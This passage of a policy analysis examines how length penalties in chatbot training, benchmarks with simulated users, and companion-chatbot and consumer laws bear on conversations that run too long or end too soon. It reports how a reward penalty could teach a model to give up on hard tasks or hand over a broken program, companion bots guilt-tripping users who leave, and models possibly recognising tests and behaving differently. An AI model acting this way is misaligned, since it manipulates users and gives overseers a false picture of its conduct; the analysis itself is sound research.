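Here $R_{\text{task}}$ measures success from 0 to 1, for instance as the share of a program's tests that pass. $C$ is the penalty for interaction. It depends on the number of turns $n$ as a share of the maximum $N$, and on the lengths of the user's messages ($u$) and the assistant's ($a$), each as a share of a fixed budget. The researchers set $w$ to 0.01, so the penalty lowers the reward by at most a hundredth of the reward for complete success.

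| Task | Score without charge | Score with charge | Assistant turns without | Assistant turns with | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82.2 | 79.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 871 | 541 |
| Coding | 54.4 | 51.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 527 | 460 |
| Writing | 19.2 | 19.1 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1,396 | 960 |

In writing tasks, every conversation without the charge ran to the six-turn limit. With the charge, the model used about a fifth fewer turns and showed the user almost a third fewer tokens, and its documents were about as close to the reference text as before. The charge seems to have removed mostly unnecessary conversation in these tasks. In maths and coding, scores fell by about three points, which could be chance but could also mean that the model sometimes stopped too soon.

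A larger charge would make early ending pay. The model gains from another turn only if

$$\Delta R_{\text{task}} > w\,\Delta C$$

Suppose a program passes nine of its ten tests, and one more turn would fix the last, raising the task score by 0.1. With a six-turn limit, the turn adds 0.083 to $C$, and the two messages might add another 0.05, for a total of 0.133. At $w = 0.01$ the penalty for the turn is 0.0013, so the model should make the repair. At $w = 1$ the penalty is 0.133, more than the 0.1 gain, and training would teach the model to hand over the broken program. The penalty equals the gain when $w$ is about 0.75.

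Even a tiny penalty for longer conversations can teach a model to give up on hard tasks. The training method compares several conversations about the same task and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose three attempts earn no reward for the task and receive penalties of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007. Their scores are +1, 0 and −1, the same as if they had earned rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the shortest failure is reinforced as strongly as a complete success could be in another group. On tasks the model always solves, this scoring only trains it to be brief, which is harmless. A developer could avoid the problem by penalizing length only in successful conversations. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether their model gave up sooner on problems it couldn't solve.

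Counting only turns can also make a worse assistant look more efficient. In the same study, a model trained with the same reward but without the drafting and prediction steps ended its coding conversations after the first program. When that program failed a test, the model's average score stayed at 30, while the full method used the user's feedback and reached 46. The untrained model also stopped after one program, so the penalty probably didn't cause the early stopping.

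Zeng and colleagues penalise the model for messages the user has to read or write but not for its hidden drafts, so the penalty represents the user's effort. A provider that wanted to save computing would penalise the hidden text too. With a negative $w$, the formula would reward the model for every extra turn, much as Chai's reward model favoured replies that kept people writing.

### Artificial users, recognised tests and disputed endings

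Simulated users don't get tired, bored or attached. In ImpactBench, ten experts rated 81% of a sample of conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of the sample. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the failure rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour. This limitation matters less for comparisons that use the same simulated user in both conditions, such as busy and quiet hours. To estimate everyday rates, an auditor would need conversations that real users agreed to share. Even those would miss people who left in frustration, unless someone asked them why they left.

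Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out for their results. Testing with ordinary accounts and tasks makes this less likely, and a persistent gap between test results and shared conversations would be a warning sign. A company could also train its model on a published test. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping 229 longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest violation rates on both these and the public messages, so their improvement was not limited to questions the companies could have seen.

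Disagreement about when a chat should end is harder to resolve. When several experts judged the same ImpactBench conversations on four HumaneBench criteria, pairs of them agreed between 44% and 73% of the time. They disagreed most about whether a model had helped someone learn step by step, because that judgment depends on what they think the person needed. If the model refused to write the student's essay, someone who thinks the student needed an essay would say the chat ended too early, while someone who thinks the student needed to learn would call the refusal good teaching.

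An auditor can calculate the two error rates from scripts where few people would dispute whether the conversation should end, such as one where a program still fails its tests or one where the user has said thanks and goodbye. The auditor can report disputed conversations separately, along with how much the graders disagreed. These scripts leave out much of what happens on companion apps, where people often come without a task. There, the user is probably the best judge of whether a conversation was too long or too short, if asked the next day rather than while still chatting.

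## Laws on companion chatbots and on silent cuts in service

Companies have little reason to publish unfavorable audits, so legal requirements matter a great deal. The new chatbot laws mostly aim to stop companion apps from harming users or keeping them in conversation too long. A user who gets a weaker model or an unfinished answer has to rely on general consumer law.

### What California enacted and what it dropped

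California's SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025, covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The enacted text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, which probably includes Claude Code. ChatGPT is harder to classify, because most people use it for ordinary tasks but some treat it as a partner.

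An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The founder of Chai, a companion app, put a typical session at 90 minutes, so many heavy users would never see the reminder. For adults, the operator only has to disclose that the chatbot is artificial, and only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.

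From July 2027 operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The law limits the reports to this information, so they won't cover session lengths or how chatbots reply when users say goodbye. The number of referrals doesn't show whether anyone got help, because a chatbot that gives a hotline number and ends the conversation adds as much to the count as one that keeps talking until the person has called.

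Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order and for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In *Companion Chatbots* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary analyzed a July draft that included the same right to sue. The committee explained that a user would have to show real harm, such as a mental illness that got worse, and that a missing notice alone would not be enough.

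That draft went much further than the enacted law, which contains none of these requirements. Operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The first rule might have covered a companion that is usually distant but occasionally says it loves the user. Independent auditors would have checked compliance, and operators would have published summaries of the results.

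The rule on engagement would have covered Chai's reward model, which favoured replies that users were likely to answer. It could also have covered a chatbot that asks a frightened person what happened, because questions also raise response rates. The committee's commentary describes the rule as a limit on "excessive" engagement, but the draft itself used the word "increased". A company could have complied with the literal wording by making its chatbot curt, which would have replaced needlessly long conversations with ones cut too short.

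SB 300, a bill to amend the main duties in California's law, was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

### Laws that deal with leaving

New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, defines companion chatbots more narrowly. A system counts as a companion only if it remembers users between sessions, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). A company could escape the law by removing any one of these features. Operators must tell all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, so adults get more reminders than in California. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Like SB 243, the law doesn't prohibit a chatbot from pleading with a user who says goodbye.

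Washington's House Bill 2225 and Oregon's Senate Bill 1546, enacted in 2026 and taking effect in January 2027, come closest to banning such replies in the United States. They require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent companions from simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to end a conversation. One reply in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, "I exist solely for you, remember?", is an obvious example.

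The most effective line in the first experiment was a promise of one more thing, which expresses no distress. The wording about goodbyes may therefore not cover it, although Washington's broader rule against manipulative techniques might. These protections are also for minors, and the people such lines delayed in the experiments were adults.

China finalised rules on humanlike AI services in 2026 that include time reminders, easy exit and safety assessments. Under the draft its internet regulator published in December 2025, providers would have to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. An emotional companion service would have to offer an easy way to exit, could not obstruct users who wanted to leave, and would have to stop promptly when they asked by button or keyword. These duties applied to adults too.

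The draft required a provider to carry out a safety assessment when it launched a humanlike service or reached a million registered users. The assessment would cover how long people used the service, which California's reports leave out. The draft also required providers to give notice when they withdrew a service or feature. Notice would have helped the users who lost GPT-4o or an old Character.AI chat style, but it would not have kept either available.

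Proposals in the US Congress have focused on children's access and safety. The CHATBOT Act would require family accounts for children under 13, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would add independent audits and ban advertising targeted at children.

### The EU's KIDS Act proposal

In May 2026, the European Union had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted for the European Parliament's research service. Since February 2025, however, its general AI Act has banned systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability in a similar way. These bans might cover a companion that threatens to kill itself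 if the user leaves, but almost certainly not a message that only delays someone by a minute.

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would set a lower threshold for minors. Article 14 would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that this duty would cover general conversational chatbots as well as companions, if minors can use them. OpenAI would therefore still have this duty if it called ChatGPT an assistant.

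Providers would also have to assess a system's risks before releasing it and, unless they are small companies, monitor it afterwards. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. A social network or game could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

The limit on memory could protect users from dependency but make chatbots less helpful. A character that remembers yesterday's quarrel feels more like a friend, which may strengthen dependency. But a student who returns to a maths problem would have to explain it again, and might still get worse help. Roeingh points out that memory also matters for safety, since a child who mentioned suicide last night may need the chatbot to take that into account today. The exception would allow this, but the provider would have to decide in advance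 which memories count as necessary.

Roeingh also sees a gap in the proposal because Article 14 does not expressly address training, which produces much of a chatbot's agreeable manner. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the duty covers the system's behaviour and a provider whose training produced a clingy chatbot could still be in breach. But regulators would have to infer the problem from conversations unless they could also see the training reward.

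The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her statement goes further than the proposal, which targets designs likely to cause dependency and does not rule out a friendly chatbot. The proposal sets a minimum age for social media but not for chatbots, where it relies on parental controls instead. Galissaire (2026) questions this reliance in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, because only 32% of the French parents in a YouGov survey felt well enough supported to help their children with generative AI.

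The proposal is not yet law. The European Commission took comments until 26 November and said it would pass a summary to the European Parliament and the Council (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). In *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, supported including general chatbots and asked for independent verification of the protections.

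### How a provider could test for dependency

Some warning signs appear within a single conversation. Roeingh mentions a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people. Providers could test for these signs with scripted users before release.

Dependency takes longer to detect, because each message may look harmless while the child comes to rely on the chatbot over weeks. A provider could run a randomized comparison like the one suggested for GPT-4o, giving some existing users a more restrained version with less memory and no declarations of affection, so that no child would get a riskier product than before. It could ask both groups how much time they spent chatting, what help they received, how they felt when the service was unavailable and how often they saw friends.

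The French survey's results can be used to estimate how large such a test would have to be. The survey covered 970 people aged 11 to 17, and 59% of those who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. If the restrained version lowered the companion figure to 49%, a provider would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A large app could easily include that many, though it would need more to compare ten-year-olds with seventeen-year-olds.

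Galissaire warns that spending more time than intended is not evidence of addiction. Even with the experiment's results, regulators would still have to decide how large a difference makes a design "likely" to create dependency.

### What protects users who receive less

EU law already gives consumers some protection against worse service. Directive 2019/770 applies to digital services that people pay for, and to free ones if the provider uses users' personal data for more than supplying the service and meeting legal duties. Someone who uses ChatGPT for free could have rights under it. A programmer who uses Claude Code for a business usually would not, because the directive protects only consumers.

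The service must match the contract and have the quality and performance that people can reasonably expect of that type of service, which depends partly on the company's public statements. With a subscription, the service has to meet this standard throughout, and if a defect becomes apparent, the company has to prove that it did. This burden of proof helps with the moral hazard described earlier, since the company holds the records, but it applies only once a defect is noticed, and users may never notice a silent cut.

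A company that wants to change a service during a contract, beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard, has to meet several conditions:

- The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it.
- The change must not cost the consumer anything extra.
- The company must tell the consumer about it clearly.
- If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days.

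Consumers lose the right to cancel if they can keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and it still meets the standard. That would make it hard to complain about Anthropic's lower default effort in March 2026, since Anthropic announced the change in the program and most users could choose high effort again. Subscribers who couldn't change the setting in the desktop app would have a stronger case. Because the bug that erased Claude's reasoning was an accident, consumers' rights would depend on whether the service still met the standard. If it didn't, they could ask for a repair, and in some circumstances a lower price. The 3% drop from shorter messages might be too minor to justify cancelling.

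The standard of reasonable expectations is vague for a product that changes every few weeks. Few people could say how long a chatbot should think about a tax question. If every provider reduced its effort at once, the normal quality for that type of service would fall, and consumers could reasonably expect less.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission would have an easy case against a company that advertised one model and secretly supplied a cheaper one. It would have a harder case against a company that never promised a particular level of effort and then lowered it, because it would have to show that the company's silence misled people.

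The best-known precedents for silent cuts involve mobile data and phones. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission sued AT&T for selling "unlimited" data plans and then slowing customers' connections after they had used a certain amount. The commission argued that AT&T had not adequately disclosed this, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $60 million. AT&T's plans resemble a flat-fee chatbot subscription whose heaviest users get less computing than they were led to expect.

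Apple's case is closer to Anthropic's, because both companies gave a purpose that would also benefit users. Apple's software slowed older iPhones, and the company said this prevented sudden shutdowns. Despite this reason, Apple agreed in 2020 to pay €25 million in France for failing to tell users that updates could slow their phones. But a phone's speed is much easier to measure than the quality of an answer, so neither case settles how a court would treat a chatbot that sometimes does less.

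### How the laws compare

| Law | Error it addresses | What someone has to show | Who checks | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Harm from companions; long sessions by known minors | A violation that caused an injury | Courts, when users sue | Court orders; actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| New York's companion law | Users forgetting they are talking to AI; lack of crisis procedures | A missing notice or procedure | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
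| Washington and Oregon laws | Manipulating minors into staying | No reasonable measures against it | Courts; also the attorney general in Washington | Damages and court orders |
| China's rules, as drafted | Obstructing exit and overuse; withdrawal without notice | Breach of a listed duty | Regulators, using providers' assessments | Warnings; suspension of the service |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Emotional dependency in minors | A design likely to cause it | AI Act authorities | Up to 6% of global revenue for very large platforms |
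| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | Manipulation of any kind | A distorted decision and likely significant harm | National authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue |
| EU Directive 2019/770 | Receiving less than agreed or expected | A service below standard, or a change without the required notice | Courts, when consumers complain | Repair, lower price or cancellation |
| US FTC Act, Section 5 | Either error, if the practice is deceptive or unfair | A misleading claim or omission that matters, or substantial unavoidable injury | Federal Trade Commission | Court orders; usually no fine for a first violation |

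The 6% figure comes from LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, which describes how the proposal would treat very large platforms. These platforms would also have to undergo independent audits and prove that their services are safe, and the Commission would aim to finish investigations within 90 days. It is less clear what a smaller companion app would face. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that AI Act authorities would supervise chatbots, while Digital Services Act authorities would supervise social media. A chatbot built into a social network could fall under both.

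None of the laws in the table requires a company to report both how often its chatbot prolongs conversations after users are finished and how often it cuts conversations short. The duty to show that a service is up to standard comes closest to requiring the second figure, but it arises only after someone complains.

### Enforcement so far

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they measure harm before and after release. The orders don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. The answers could include internal records that outsiders lack, such as tests comparing a clingy character with a restrained one. The inquiry focuses on effects on children and teenagers,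 so it is less likely to uncover cuts in effort.

Other regulators have acted on matters that are easier to prove than dependency. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly for lacking effective age checks. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI and the eight states' suits against OpenAI deal more directly with harm to young users, but courts have not yet decided whether the companies unlawfully designed their products to keep people using them.

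The European Commission has more experience with addictive design on social media than in chatbots. In early 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. This suggests that a regulator can build a case on a product's design without first proving harm to a particular person.

European politicians have complained that laws covering chatbots are enforced too weakly. *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January that lawmakers wanted the Commission to use the laws it already had. SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures* reports that a parliamentary committee also asked for firm enforcement of the AI Act's rules on manipulative chatbots.

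### Speech, privacy and the value of companionship

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed California's July draft because the draft restricted what chatbots may say. Under the First Amendment, a court would probably ask whether the state had a compelling interest and had limited speech no more than necessary. The foundation doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify rules for all users, including adults. This objection has more force against a ban on encouraging any increase in use than against a rule against guilt-tripping a child who has said goodbye, because the latter restricts much less speech and protects people less able to resist.

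Reporting duties can raise the same problem. A federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The Assembly committee thought the draft's suicide reports carried a similar but smaller risk. It expected the required reminders that a chatbot is not human would survive a legal challenge, since they state an undisputed fact. By the same reasoning, a law that made companies publish session lengths would probably be safer than one that made them count their own "manipulative" replies.

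Industry groups led by TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to private lawsuits, arguing that a company could be liable for a glitch in one reminder. Plaintiffs must have suffered a real injury, which addresses most of that concern. The groups preferred that only the attorney general enforce the law. Enforcement would then be more consistent, but users would depend on one office's priorities.

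Privacy is a harder problem for the EU proposal, whose protections would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18. Adults would have to verify their age or accept a chatbot with restricted memory. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European Consumer Organisation, told The New York Times that age verification raised serious privacy concerns and was no "silver bullet". The technology lobby CCIA Europe warned that the data would attract criminals. The Commission's answer is a verification tool designed to protect privacy. California avoids the problem by protecting only users the operator knows to be minors, but that gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. A right to leave without obstruction, as in China's draft, could protect everyone without an age check.

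Some people also value companions because talking to them feels like a relationship. A lonely teenager may get comfort from a character that remembers them, and a strict reading of "emotional dependencies" could lead a provider to remove that character. The best response is to regulate specific behaviour, such as pleading, threats and claims to be irreplaceable, before restricting warmth or memory. Flourish shows that a companion doesn't need to plead with users to stay.
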